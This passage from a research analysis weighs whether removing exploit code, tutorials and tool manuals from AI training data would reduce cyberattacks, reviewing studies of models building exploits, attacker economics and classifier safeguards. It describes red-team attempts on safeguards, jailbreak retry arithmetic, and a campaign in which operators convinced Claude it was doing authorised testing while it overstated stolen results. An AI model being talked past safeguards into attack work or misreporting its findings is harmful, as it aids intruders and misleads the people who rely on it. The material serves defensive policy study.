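If *r* is 30%, a model that can build exploits for 5% of flaws loses 28.5 percentage points. A model that can build them for 40%, close to Mythos Preview's rate on Windows, loses 18 points, and one that can build them for 90% loses 3. The real loss would probably be smaller, because people tend to publish exploits for the easier flaws, which a model is most likely to exploit by itself. A filter on specific exploits therefore becomes less useful as models improve, but at a success rate of 8 out of 21, it is still of some use for a model that has no search tool.

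### A flaw with no public exploit

Heelan, a security researcher, ran a similar experiment in January 2026 without a patch. He used a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 had found the flaw for him, so there was no public exploit that another model could have learned in training or looked up. He then asked agents built on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to exploit it in six scenarios with different defences and goals.

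The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. They solved most scenarios in less than an hour, and a full-length run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours, in a run that cost about $50, but Heelan had four agents working in parallel and put the true cost nearer $150.

Heelan attributed the success partly to how easy it is to check an exploit. The agents read the source code, tried something, and saw whether it worked. Running the program gave them information they would otherwise have needed from a document, which helps explain why they could do without a published example. Heelan thought his results were less informative about work inside a company's network, where one wrong action may reveal the attacker.

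QuickJS is also a much easier target than a browser. Heelan estimated that it has a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times less complex.

### Nine hundred tasks

*ExploitGym* (May 2026) is a much larger test, with 898 tasks based on real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has two hours to turn the input into a working exploit. The researchers blocked web access except for downloads of software packages and programming tools.

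With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model succeeded on more than 15. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

These figures count only exploits that used the intended flaw. A second AI agent read the record of each successful run and rejected those that had used a different flaw or reproduced a known public exploit. When human experts checked 58 successful runs, one of the two judging agents agreed with them on all 58 and the other on 56. However, it is harder to tell from the record whether an agent remembered an idea than whether it copied a file.

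The risk that the models had memorized solutions is greatest for some of the Linux tasks, which came from a Google program that publishes exploits and detailed write-ups. But only 12 of Mythos Preview's successes and 22 of GPT-5.5's were Linux tasks of any kind, so memory of those write-ups can't explain most of the results. Complete solutions to many of the other tasks are not widely available.

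In one example, GPT-5.4 received a five-line input that triggered a flaw first reported in October 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. The input caused only a harmless error message in the normal version of the program. The agent turned it into a working exploit in 71 minutes for $15.80, but failed once the researchers switched the defences back on.

*ExploitGym* is a useful check on Anthropic's study because academic researchers designed it. It is not fully independent, because employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among its co-authors and Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview.

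### Knowing the lock and knowing about locks

These experiments show that strong models can exploit many flaws without having seen an exploit for them. But all the tested models may have learned general techniques from textbooks, talks and thousands of exploits for older flaws, so the experiments don't show that a model could do this if it had never read about exploitation.

Some evidence suggests that the models relied on known techniques. Heelan wrote that none of his agents' exploits broke a defence in a new, general way. They used known gaps in those defences that human exploit writers also use. *ExploitGym* also describes several of its agents' methods for getting past defences as already known, and cites public sources for them, including an exploit from 2016. The models seem more likely to have learned these methods from published sources than to have worked them out themselves.

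The evidence is mixed. Heelan found no published description of GPT-5.2's approach to the hardest scenario, although he suspected that experienced exploit writers knew it. A model that can combine known parts in an unfamiliar way might still be able to build an exploit if a few of those parts were missing from its training data.

Two studies suggest that knowledge of technique can make a large difference. *EvoPoC* (Liang, Chen et al., 2026) tested GPT-5 on a flaw in a smart contract, a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain. GPT-5 recognised the flaw in all five runs but never worked out how to exploit it. When the researchers gave it notes on how such contracts work, their common failures and the common ways to exploit them, it found a workable strategy every time and wrote a working exploit in four of the five runs. The researchers chose notes relevant to this flaw, so the example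 exaggerates how much an ordinary library of notes would help. Their full system, which collected such notes automatically from audits and past exploits, reproduced 85 of 88 historical attacks.

*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) describes a system that gave an agent hints about techniques during hacking competitions. Without the hints, the agent completely solved 14 fewer challenges on one test set. It also failed to identify the vulnerability in 24 challenges, compared with 18 when it had the hints.

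The models in both studies had ordinary training, yet notes on technique still helped them. A model that had never learned the techniques might need the notes more. But the notes came from retrieval, which suggests that an attacker could get around a technique filter by having the model retrieve similar notes.

### What this means for exploit code, tutorials and tools

The argument against filtering is strongest when the filter removes only the exploit for a particular flaw. If Mythos Preview can build its own exploit for CVE-1900-2041 from the patch, deleting the published one from its training data does little to protect ParcelGate servers. Deleting every published exploit might protect them more, because a model may learn general technique from many specific examples. None of these experiments tested the effect of deleting them all, since all the models may have trained on exploits for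 other flaws.

The average cost of $2,000 also gives published exploits some advantage. A criminal who wants to attack a few small companies may not pay that much for an exploit he could download for free. The cost matters less to someone who can use one exploit against thousands of machines, and it will probably fall.

For the same reason, the novelty-only proposal can't protect unpatched systems for long after a flaw's patch appears, even if the filter keeps a private exploit out of every training set.

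The experiments leave the most doubt about technique tutorials. If strong models depend on what they learned from tutorials, removing them could make a model worse at exploiting every flaw, including flaws nobody has found yet. A filter would probably have to remove write-ups of hacking competitions too. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) describes turning 6,188 of them into training material for security agents. Write-ups include the commands people tried and how they corrected mistakes, as well as the final exploit, which may be why they helped Shao and colleagues' agent more than finished scripts did.

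It is uncertain whether such a filter would work. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about which knowledge a filter can remove, this one might remove the details of one exploitation technique. It probably wouldn't remove the habit of testing a guess about how a program uses memory, because programmers learn that from ordinary debugging.

The models did not need the packaged tools to build these exploits. *ExploitGym*'s agents had no special exploitation tools, and the models in Anthropic's study had only a command line, a text editor, standard tools for analysing programs and a few scripts for running their code. Filtering out Metasploit's manuals would therefore be unlikely to stop a similar model from writing an exploit. It might still make the model worse at operating Metasploit, which attackers also use before and after the exploit runs, for work such as scanning a network or controlling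 a machine they have entered. The experiments stopped once an exploit worked, so they provide little evidence about such work.

### Models that can't build their own

Weaker models may depend more on code they can copy. In *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025), models given only a public description produced a valid proof of concept for 8% of the vulnerabilities tested. Missing information about the target, such as how its files were arranged, accounted for 86.4% of the failures. A published exploit usually contains such details, so a model at this level that had memorized the exploit could succeed where it would otherwise fail.

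*CTFusion* (2026) offers some evidence that older models rely on memory. The researchers told an agent to use its own reasoning and not prior knowledge of the challenge. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number of solved problems fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Memory's contribution could be larger than this drop, because an instruction can't make a model forget. It could also be smaller, because the instruction discouraged the agent from searching for existing solutions and may have made it avoid useful general knowledge.

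Training a small model on published exploits has had mixed results. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* tested an 8-billion-parameter model before and after fine-tuning on rewritten exploits for more than 4,500 CVEs. The model's average score rose from 6.58 to 9.38 out of 26 on flaws that let an attacker run their own code, but fell from 13.53 to 10.18 on path traversal flaws, which expose files that should be off limits.

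Another model graded the exploits by comparing them with published ones, and nobody ran them. Much of the gain came from points for safe and repeatable code. The model's score for attacking the right flaw in the right way rose only from 0.77 to 1.03 out of 5. A 30-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 10.44 overall without the extra training, higher than the small model scored after training on thousands of exploits.

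A filter on specific exploits is therefore most likely to work when the model is weak and has no search tool, and the user can't supply the exploit. The benefit may not last long. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 built 2 Firefox proofs of concept and Opus 4.8 built 11, and an attacker who can get the newer model has no reason to use the older one.

### The missing experiment

Records of successful attacks aren't enough to establish what a model needed to learn first. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes an audit of such records, in which the agents usually spent many steps inspecting the target and correcting their attempts. This makes it unlikely that they had simply memorised the answers, but the researchers could not rule out that the models had already seen public write-ups, advisories or sketches of the exploits.

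A direct test would train several strong coding models that differ only in their security material. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for exploits. It would need at least five models:

| Removed from training | What a comparison with the first model would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | |
| Exploit code for particular flaws | Whether the model learns to attack from worked examples |
| Tutorials and write-ups on technique | Whether it needs explanations |
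| Manuals and module code for packaged tools | Whether it needs to have learned the tools |
| All three | Whether general programming skill is enough |

The models would need the same architecture and the same amount of training. Researchers would replace the deleted documents with ordinary code so that the filtered models didn't learn from less text. Any later training would also have to be the same. If developers rewarded all five models for breaking into test servers, the filtered ones might rediscover the techniques, so it would be worth testing the models before and after that stage.

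The researchers would then give every model the same flaws, all disclosed after its cutoff. In the first condition, the models would have only the patch. In the second, they would also have a library of tutorials and old exploits, but no exploit for the flaw being tested. In the third, they could look up that exploit as well. If the model trained without any of the three kinds of material failed in the first condition but caught up with the unfiltered model in the second, learning techniques in training would matter, but the model could look them up instead. If it caught up only in the third, it would still depend on having an exploit to copy. If it did as well as the unfiltered model in the first condition, filtering exploits would achieve very little for strong coding models.

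The main practical difficulty is that the models must be able to write exploits at all. Rathi and Radford could study filtered medical knowledge in small models, but models of that size would probably fail every exploitation task regardless of their training data. Partial credit would help, because a filter might have a measurable effect on the early steps of a task even if no model finished it. The exploit-development test that *Feyospace-v1* used, for example, has 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's code.

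The test would also need many more flaws than Anthropic used. Researchers would need about 200 flaws for each model to detect a fall in the success rate from 38% to 25% with the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of finding a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm). Giving every model the same flaws could reduce that number somewhat.

Training five large models is expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions a possible shortcut, in which developers train a model so that knowledge of a dangerous subject is confined to a small group of parameters, which they can delete afterwards. One training run then gives two models, with and without that knowledge. This would make a close comparison cheaper, although researchers would have to check that deleting the parameters has the same effect as never training on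 the documents.

The protein study trains models of several sizes on data with different amounts of filtering, then measures how much computing it takes to restore the lost ability by fine-tuning. The same experiment with exploits would show whether filtering becomes a larger or smaller obstacle as coding models become more capable, and how much computing an attacker with the weights would need to overcome it.

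## Whether easily available attack code changes what attackers do

Attackers leave most public exploits unused, although the futility argument assumes that those who want them already use them. Whether a model changes this depends on why the exploits go unused. A model might help an attacker who downloads the ParcelGate exploit but can't get it to run, but an attacker who ignores the exploit because no worthwhile target uses ParcelGate will keep ignoring it, even if the model was trained on it.

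### When free code changes a decision

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, describe the choice as a matter of profit. An attacker pays a fixed cost *C*₀ to get a working exploit, then a cost *c* for each machine he tries, up to a limit of *κ* machines. A share *n* of machines run the vulnerable software, a share *θ* of those have the patch, and each success is worth *ρ*. He attacks if

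*C*₀ < *κ*[*ρn*(1 − *θ*) − *c*]

Suppose an attacker can try 10,000 servers at 10 cents each. If 1% of them run the vulnerable software, half of those are unpatched and each break-in is worth $100, he can expect 50 break-ins and a profit of $4,000 after paying for the attempts. If writing an exploit would cost him $6,000, he does nothing until somebody publishes one. If it would cost him $2,000, he attacks whether or not somebody publishes one. Once 90% of the software's users have patched, he can expect only 10 break-ins, which would just cover the cost of the attempts, so even a free exploit isn't worth using.

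A model that repairs or adapts public code also lowers *C*₀, and it may raise *κ* by doing more of the work. A filter stops an attack only if it makes the attack unprofitable again, but it may still reduce the number of machines an attacker can try.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

Arora and colleagues studied attackers' behaviour with 14 honeypots, computers with no legitimate users that are set up to be attacked. They recorded traffic during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, checked it for attacks on 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities, and found attacks on only 44 of them.

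Arora and colleagues' estimates of how publication and patching affect attacks depend a good deal on the method. In their simplest comparison, publishing a vulnerability added 0.74 attacks per machine per day (standard error 0.33), and patching one that was already public removed 0.48 (standard error 0.24). In a regression that allowed for fixed differences between vulnerabilities, the effect of publication was much smaller, at 0.11, and patches appeared to increase attacks by 0.17. When the regression also allowed for the time since publication and patching, patches for known vulnerabilities again reduced attacks.

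The first attack came after an average of 40 days for flaws published without a patch and 16 days for flaws published with one. This suggests that attackers were learning from patches long before AI models could process them.

The paper also estimates the effect of public exploit code, the result most relevant to filtering. Public code was associated with 0.09 fewer attacks per day (standard error 0.14). But the regression already had a separate term for nearly every other flaw that attracted attacks, so this estimate depends on a single vulnerability and is not evidence that public code makes no difference. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

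Antivirus data show a much larger change at disclosure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise a study that used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 vulnerabilities attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude. Part of the rise may come from a change in measurement, because the study counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. The study had public exploit dates for only four of the 18 vulnerabilities, all within a day of disclosure, so it can't separate the effect of the code from that of the announcement.

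This problem is common because many exploits appear almost as soon as the flaw is announced. According to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, the median delay in Householder and colleagues' data was 2 days and the mean was 91. A minority of exploits took so long that they raised the mean.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full disclosure of vulnerabilities with more limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more of the target population. According to a course summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks did not change, but attackers concentrated them in an earlier and shorter period.

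An earlier attack can still do more harm, because fewer companies have patched. If a model lets attackers use a public exploit a week sooner, the number of victims could rise even if the number of attacks doesn't, so counting attacks would not capture the added harm.

### Most exploited flaws have no recorded public exploit

Three data sets suggest that most of the flaws attackers exploit have no public attack code, which would mean that attackers do not depend on it. The oldest comes from *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013), which compared the public archive Exploit-DB with the vulnerabilities that the antivirus company Symantec had seen in attacks.

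| Study | Vulnerabilities exploited by attackers | Of these, with a recorded public exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Allodi and Massacci | 1,277 | 393 (31%) |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 921 | About 365 (40%) |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | 3,758 | 1,367 (36%) |

(The figure for Jacobs and colleagues follows from the exploitation rate they report for flaws with published code.)

All three studies relied heavily on Exploit-DB, so they may have missed exploits that were posted only on code-sharing sites. The table also counts vulnerabilities rather than victims, and a few flaws with excellent public exploits could account for a large share of the harm. Even so, attackers evidently get many exploits elsewhere, by writing them, buying them or copying them from other attackers.

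Attackers often have an exploit before the public knows about the flaw. Charrier and Weiner, whose analysis Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, tracked 138 vulnerabilities that were disclosed in 2023 and exploited by attackers, 97 of them as zero-days. Filtering public exploits from training data could not have prevented the first attacks on those 97 flaws, although it might have hindered later attackers who copied those attacks.

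### Publication or popularity?

Attackers are much more likely to exploit vulnerabilities that have public exploit code. In Jacobs and colleagues' data, attackers exploited 3.7% of all vulnerabilities within a year, compared with 16.5% of those with published proof-of-concept code and 37.1% of those with a packaged exploit. Most vulnerabilities with a packaged exploit therefore had no recorded attack in that time.

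Security researchers write exploits for important software, and attackers want to break into the same software, so packaging an exploit may not itself make an attack ten times as likely. In the regression by Jacobs and colleagues, the odds of an attack were about 7 times as high for vulnerabilities with a packaged exploit, about 4.5 times as high for those with a published proof of concept, and about 11 times as high for those in Microsoft products. The researchers attribute the Microsoft result partly to how widely people use the company's products.

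The regression controlled for the vendor, so the vendor's popularity can't explain the whole association. But a vendor can sell both popular and obscure products, so product popularity could still explain part of it. The data also record whether code existed but not whether it came before the first attack, and researchers sometimes write a Metasploit module because attackers are already using the flaw.

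Errors in the records can further strengthen the association between public code and attacks. If a feed records the publication of an exploit as an attack, public code will appear to predict attacks partly for that reason. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy corrected a feed with this error, the number of vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation fell from 5,620 to 3,574, and the number apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

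Mosk provides a useful comparison across vendors, based on vulnerabilities published from January 2024 to March 2026 and followed until October 2026:

| Vendors | Flaws with public exploit code | Flaws exploited by attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 large US firms | 4.61% | 2.39% |
| 26 other large non-Chinese firms | 2.53% | 1.42% |
| Chinese firms | 2.25% | 1.61% |
| All other vendors | 4.75% | 1.49% |

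The last group includes thousands of vendors, down to people who write website plugins. Their flaws have public exploits slightly more often than those of the large US firms, but attackers exploit a much smaller share of them. Their flaws have public exploits almost twice as often as those of the 26 other large firms, but attackers exploit both groups' flaws at nearly the same rate. Attackers seem to care more about which systems an exploit would let them into than about whether one is available.

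Publication sometimes leads directly to attacks. *Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) cites two cases from 2018. In one, technical write-ups of an Internet Explorer flaw led criminals to develop exploits for it. In the other, attackers used a Windows flaw within two days of the release of a proof of concept. These cases don't show how often publication leads to attacks. A filter aimed only at exploit code would also leave explanations like those in the first case in the training data.

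### More flaws to choose from

A sudden increase in published vulnerabilities is a better test than comparing popular and unpopular software. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk compared what happened next at the 13 firms in the table with what happened at Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models, and at the 26 other large firms, which did not have access at the launch.

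After the launch, disclosures by the Glasswing firms more than doubled relative to those by the Chinese firms. The share of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. This share fell mostly because the firms disclosed more vulnerabilities. Both before and after the launch, they disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months, while their total disclosures rose by at least two thirds.

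Public exploit code increased with disclosures. Relative to the 26 other large firms, the number of Glasswing flaws with public code rose by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not detectably change. A scoring system that predicts exploitation rated the new flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones, although its early scores depend largely on a flaw's features and not on observed attacks.

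Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws with the best expected return. If so, more public code gives them more choice without causing more attacks. This fits the profit model, in which *κ* limits how much one attacker can do.

The result is uncertain. Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share suggestive because only 13 firms had access. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks on those firms but not a moderate increase. His longest window is three months, so it would miss any attackers who return to the new flaws later.

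The finding also supports the futility argument less than it first appears to. If attackers ignored the new exploits because they already had enough good ones, a model that knows about more exploits changes little. If they lacked the people to adapt and use them, a capable model could do some of that work. Mosk's data fit both explanations. They also come from a period when attackers did not have Mythos Preview, so his results describe the effect of more public code on attackers who mostly worked without the strongest models.

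### What criminals pay for

Criminals pay for exploits even when the vulnerability is public. One product is the exploit kit, a web server that checks a visitor's computer for known flaws and uses them to install malicious software. Allodi and Massacci collected the contents of more than 90 kits and compared them with Symantec's records:

| Where the vulnerability appeared | Share seen in attacks |
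|---|---|
| In an exploit kit | 75.7% |
| In Exploit-DB but not in a kit | 4.1% |
| In neither, only in the US vulnerability database | 2.1% |

The kits covered only 114 vulnerabilities, and their makers presumably chose flaws that worked well and affected many people, so we can't conclude that adding any given exploit to a kit would make attackers use it. Still, a flaw's presence in a kit that criminals could rent was a good sign that attackers would use it, unlike its presence in a public archive.

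Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, examined a Russian criminal market from 2010 to 2017. He needed about six months to gain admission, during which he had to build a credible identity in related forums. The exploits cost between $150 and $8,000 and mostly targeted vulnerabilities with CVE numbers.

A seller offered a Windows proof of concept for $3,000, but an administrator blocked the sale on the grounds that the exploit was public, "if not today, tomorrow". Yet the same market allowed people to sell other exploits for disclosed flaws. Customers were probably paying for work that the public code left undone, such as making the exploit reliable, combining it with malicious software and keeping the package up to date. They could even rent an exploit kit for a week or a month, which spared them from running the exploits themselves.

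Allodi also found that expensive exploits were less likely to appear in attacks at scale. Price therefore seems to limit what criminals do, even when information about the flaw is free. A model that turns rough public exploits into reliable ones could be an alternative to buying from these sellers. Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost roughly $2,000 each, which is already within the market's old price range, though attackers would need access to an equally capable model without its safeguards.

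Filtering could matter here if it made such conversions slower or less reliable. It would matter much less to a criminal who rents a finished kit, because he doesn't need a model's help with the exploit.

### Reusing open-source tools

An exploit is one part of an attack. After entering a network, an intruder has to hide, steal passwords and move to other machines, and public tools exist for all of this. In *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020), the security researcher Paul Litvak drew on malware samples and published attack reports to map how attackers used 129 open-source offensive tools.

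He found that reuse was common among both ordinary criminals and state-backed groups. Attackers especially liked libraries for running code inside another program's memory and tools for controlling a computer remotely. Many used a program called Mimikatz to steal Windows passwords and move through a network. They wrote less of their own software than one might expect, given some groups' skill.

This supports part of the futility argument, since skilled attackers do find and use public tools. But Litvak also found that attackers rarely adopted tools that required deeper understanding, and he suggested that researchers could make their releases more complicated to discourage misuse. His data can't show how many attackers tried a difficult tool and gave up, because failed attempts leave few traces in malware collections. If difficulty did deter attackers, a model that explains the tools could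 remove that obstacle, and Litvak's evidence predates such models.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes attackers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation, such as whether to move from scanning to exploitation.

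According to Anthropic, the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source penetration testing software, including network scanners, password crackers and frameworks for attacking databases. The group's own contribution was mainly the system that connected these tools to Claude and divided the campaign into small tasks. The operators also persuaded Claude that it was doing authorised security testing.

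GTG-1002 could probably have run every one of those tools without AI, but Claude provided extra labour. It could scan, read the results, try an exploit and sort stolen data faster than a human team could. A filter that removed Metasploit modules or tool manuals might have made Claude worse at this, but the operators could have supplied the documentation, and much of the work was ordinary programming and organisation.

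Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that would let outside defenders verify its account, and a single campaign can't show what state groups usually do. The campaign is still good evidence that free tools and a model can be useful together, even to an attacker who already knew how to use the tools.

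### Sixty-two volunteers with a search engine

Researchers need a trial to measure how a model changes what attackers do, because records of real attacks can't show what the same people would have done without it. Meta ran such a trial for *CyberSecEval 3* (2024), a set of security tests for its Llama 3 models. It recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half of whom had experience attacking systems.

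Each volunteer tried to break into two different practice systems of similar difficulty. In the first attempt, volunteers had internet access but no language model, which makes it a proper baseline for search alone. In the second, they had internet access and Llama 3 405B, the largest model in the series.

The novices completed 22% more stages of the attack with the model, while the experts completed 6% fewer. Both differences could have been due to chance, and Meta concluded that the model gave no significant uplift.

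That conclusion leaves open the possibility that the model helps. With 31 people in a group, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%, a trial with separate groups would need about 80 people in each. Comparing each person's scores with and without the model can reduce that number, but everyone in Meta's trial used the model second, so practice may have raised the second score and tiredness may have lowered it.

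The novices also worked at a technology company. Someone who has never used a command line might gain more from a model, or less because they can't tell when its advice is wrong. Nobody was defending the practice systems.

The trial's biggest limitation is that Llama 3 405B is far weaker than today's models. The trial is useful evidence about one model in 2024, but it can't show that current models add little to search. A new trial would have to include beginners and experts, record how long they take as well as whether they succeed, and give one group a filtered model with a search tool. Meta's trial had no such group.

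### What holds each kind of attacker back

Novices are usually limited by skill, and may not know what to do next even if an exploit works. Criminals who rent kits pay someone else to solve that problem, and a model may offer another way around it. Filtering therefore has the best chance of making a difference with novices, provided that a filtered model can't get the information they need from search results. Meta's trial is consistent with models helping novices but was too small to confirm it.

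Skilled criminals are short of time more than knowledge. They have more public flaws than they can use, and they choose the most profitable ones. A model that saves them time makes smaller victims worth attacking, so filtering exploits from its training data could reduce harm by slowing them down, though we can't estimate by how much from the market data.

State groups can pay specialists to write private exploits, and they often want a particular ministry or company rather than any vulnerable server. They are more likely to struggle with getting into that target unnoticed than with finding an exploit. Among the exploited flaws in the Glasswing firms' products, 57% were already under attack when the firms published them, so the first attackers of those flaws did not depend on publication, although not all of them worked for governments. GTG-1002 suggests that state groups also want cheap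 labour so that they can pursue many targets at once. Filtering public exploits would do little to keep them from getting either unnoticed access or cheap labour.

An automated agent can search for hours without a break, and it can make many attempts if each one costs a few dollars. Mosk reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The test networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how often a real company would stop such an attack.

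For an agent with web access, the main obstacles are making an exploit work reliably and reaching the target undetected. A training filter doesn't directly affect either. An agent confined to a sandbox with no internet connection is limited mainly by being unable to search for exploits, so what it learned in training matters more than it does for any human attacker with a browser.

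## What filtering adds to other safeguards, and what it costs

A filter may be useless against one kind of attacker and useful against another, so its total value is a sum. For each type of attacker *i*, let *A* be the number of attempted attacks in a year and *H* the average harm from a successful one. *U* is the share that succeed with the unfiltered model, and *F* the share that succeed with the filtered model plus whatever it can look up. If the filter costs *C* a year, its net value is

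*V* = Σ *A*ᵢ(*U*ᵢ − *F*ᵢ)*H*ᵢ − *C*

Suppose a developer trains two models on the same data. It hosts the larger one, which has a search tool, and publishes the weights of the smaller one. Filtering costs it $2 million a year in computing, staff and lost customers. That figure and all those in the table are invented:

| Attacker | Attempts a year | *U* | *F* | Harm per success | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
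| Novice using the hosted model | 10,000 | 6% | 5% | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Skilled attacker using the hosted model with search | 2,000 | 50% | 49% | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Attacker running the open-weight model offline | 500 | 20% | 8% | $20,000 | $1,200,000 |

The filter prevents $2.7 million of harm, so *V* is $700,000. The offline attackers make 4% of the attempts but account for 44% of the harm prevented, because they can't look up the exploits the filter removed.

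### Which number matters most

The next table changes one input at a time by 10%, always in the direction that favours the filter:

| Input | Change | Increase in *V* |
|---|---|---|
| *F* for skilled attackers | 49% to 44.1% | $4,900,000 |
| *F* for novices | 5% to 4.5% | $250,000 |
| Cost of the filter | $2 million to $1.8 million | $200,000 |
| Attempts by offline attackers | 500 to 550 | $120,000 |
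| Harm per success by skilled attackers | $50,000 to $55,000 | $100,000 |
| *F* for offline attackers | 8% to 7.2% | $80,000 |

*V* depends far more on the skilled attackers' success rate with the filtered model than on anything else in the table. For these attackers, *U* and *F* are both large and almost equal, so a small error in either one changes the gap between them a lot. If *F* were 50% instead of 49%, the filter would not reduce skilled attackers' success at all, and *V* would fall to −$300,000.

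A trial with human volunteers can't, in practice, detect a difference as small as 49% versus 50%, because it would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of doing so. Researchers could run an automated agent that many times, but they would be measuring agents rather than people.

The estimate of harm could easily be wrong by much more than 10%. One attack on a hospital may do more harm than hundreds of attacks on small shops. If the average harm from skilled attackers were ten times higher, *V* would rise by $9 million. But *H* only multiplies the gap between *U* and *F*, so if retrieval closes that gap, the filter prevents no harm, however damaging the attacks are.

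The formula also assumes that a filter leaves the number of attempts unchanged, but attackers may make fewer attempts with a slower model. Accounting for this changes each term in the sum to (*A*ᵤ*U* − *A*ₓ*F*)*H*, where *A*ᵤ and *A*ₓ are the numbers of attempts with the unfiltered and the filtered model. Suppose filtering reduces the skilled attackers' attempts by 5%, from 2,000 to 1,900. They then succeed 931 times instead of 1,000, so the filter prevents 69 successful attacks and $3.45 million in harm, compared with 20 attacks and $1 million in the original example.

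### When a classifier already blocks most attackers

The example leaves out every other safeguard. The most common one on hosted models is an output classifier, a separate program that checks conversations and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a version with two stages. A small program called a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation. If it detects anything suspicious, it passes the conversation to a language model, which helps decide whether to block it.

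Suppose a classifier stops a share *b* of attackers, who then have to rely on search alone. Their overall success rate is *bS* + (1 − *b*)*U* if the model is unfiltered and *bS* + (1 − *b*)*F* if it is filtered. The filter prevents the difference between the two:

(1 − *b*)(*U* − *F*)

If *b* is 90%, the harm that the filter prevents on the hosted model falls from $1.5 million to $150,000. Attackers who run their own copy of the open-weight model can leave out the classifier, so the filter still prevents $1.2 million of harm on that model. The total, $1.35 million, no longer covers the cost of filtering. On these numbers, the developer should filter only the open-weight model's data, provided it can do so for less than $1.2 million. Some attackers blocked on the hosted model might switch to the open-weight one, which would make filtering it more valuable.

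The value of *b* is hard to know. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, 83% of attackers would get at least one answer within 20 tries. The true share may be much lower, because real tries aren't independent and OpenAI has classifiers and account monitoring behind the refusals. Attackers would also need much more than a single answer to complete an attack.

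Outside testers had little success against Opus 5's safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on them and completed one of the set tasks, using prompts written for that task. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. A third firm, Grayswan, ran an automated attacker that made 150 attempts at each task, all of which failed. Anthropic still doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust, and a criminal group could spend much longer than 100 hours.

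Attackers who get past a classifier are probably more skilled than average, and a filter does little to lower skilled attackers' success rate. But a jailbreak can't extract what a model never learned, so a filter adds a second barrier, though only to the extent that the jailbroken model can't find the missing material with its search tool or can't use it as well as if it had learned it in training.

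Classifiers have another advantage, which is that they can distinguish between uses of the same knowledge. Anthropic sorts requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories:

- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers block.
- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or penetration testing, which they also block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users.
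- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems, which they allow in many cases but still block in a large fraction.
- Benign use, such as fixing known flaws, analysing malware, studying for a security qualification or asking about historical vulnerabilities, which they are meant to allow.

A student and a criminal might both need to understand the public exploit for ParcelGate. A classifier can allow the student's question about how it works and block the criminal's request to adapt it, although it will sometimes confuse the two. Filtering can't make this distinction, because the decision to keep or delete the page applies to both of them.

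### Approved users and gated libraries

Security professionals do much of the same work as attackers, so a strict classifier blocks some of their work too. Verified access reduces this problem by removing some of the blocks for users whose identity the developer has checked. Under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, approved users of Opus 5 can search for and confirm flaws, and companies can apply to use the model for penetration testing.

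The developer of an open-weight model could check people's identities before they download it, but this wouldn't restrict access for long, because anyone with a copy could pass it on.

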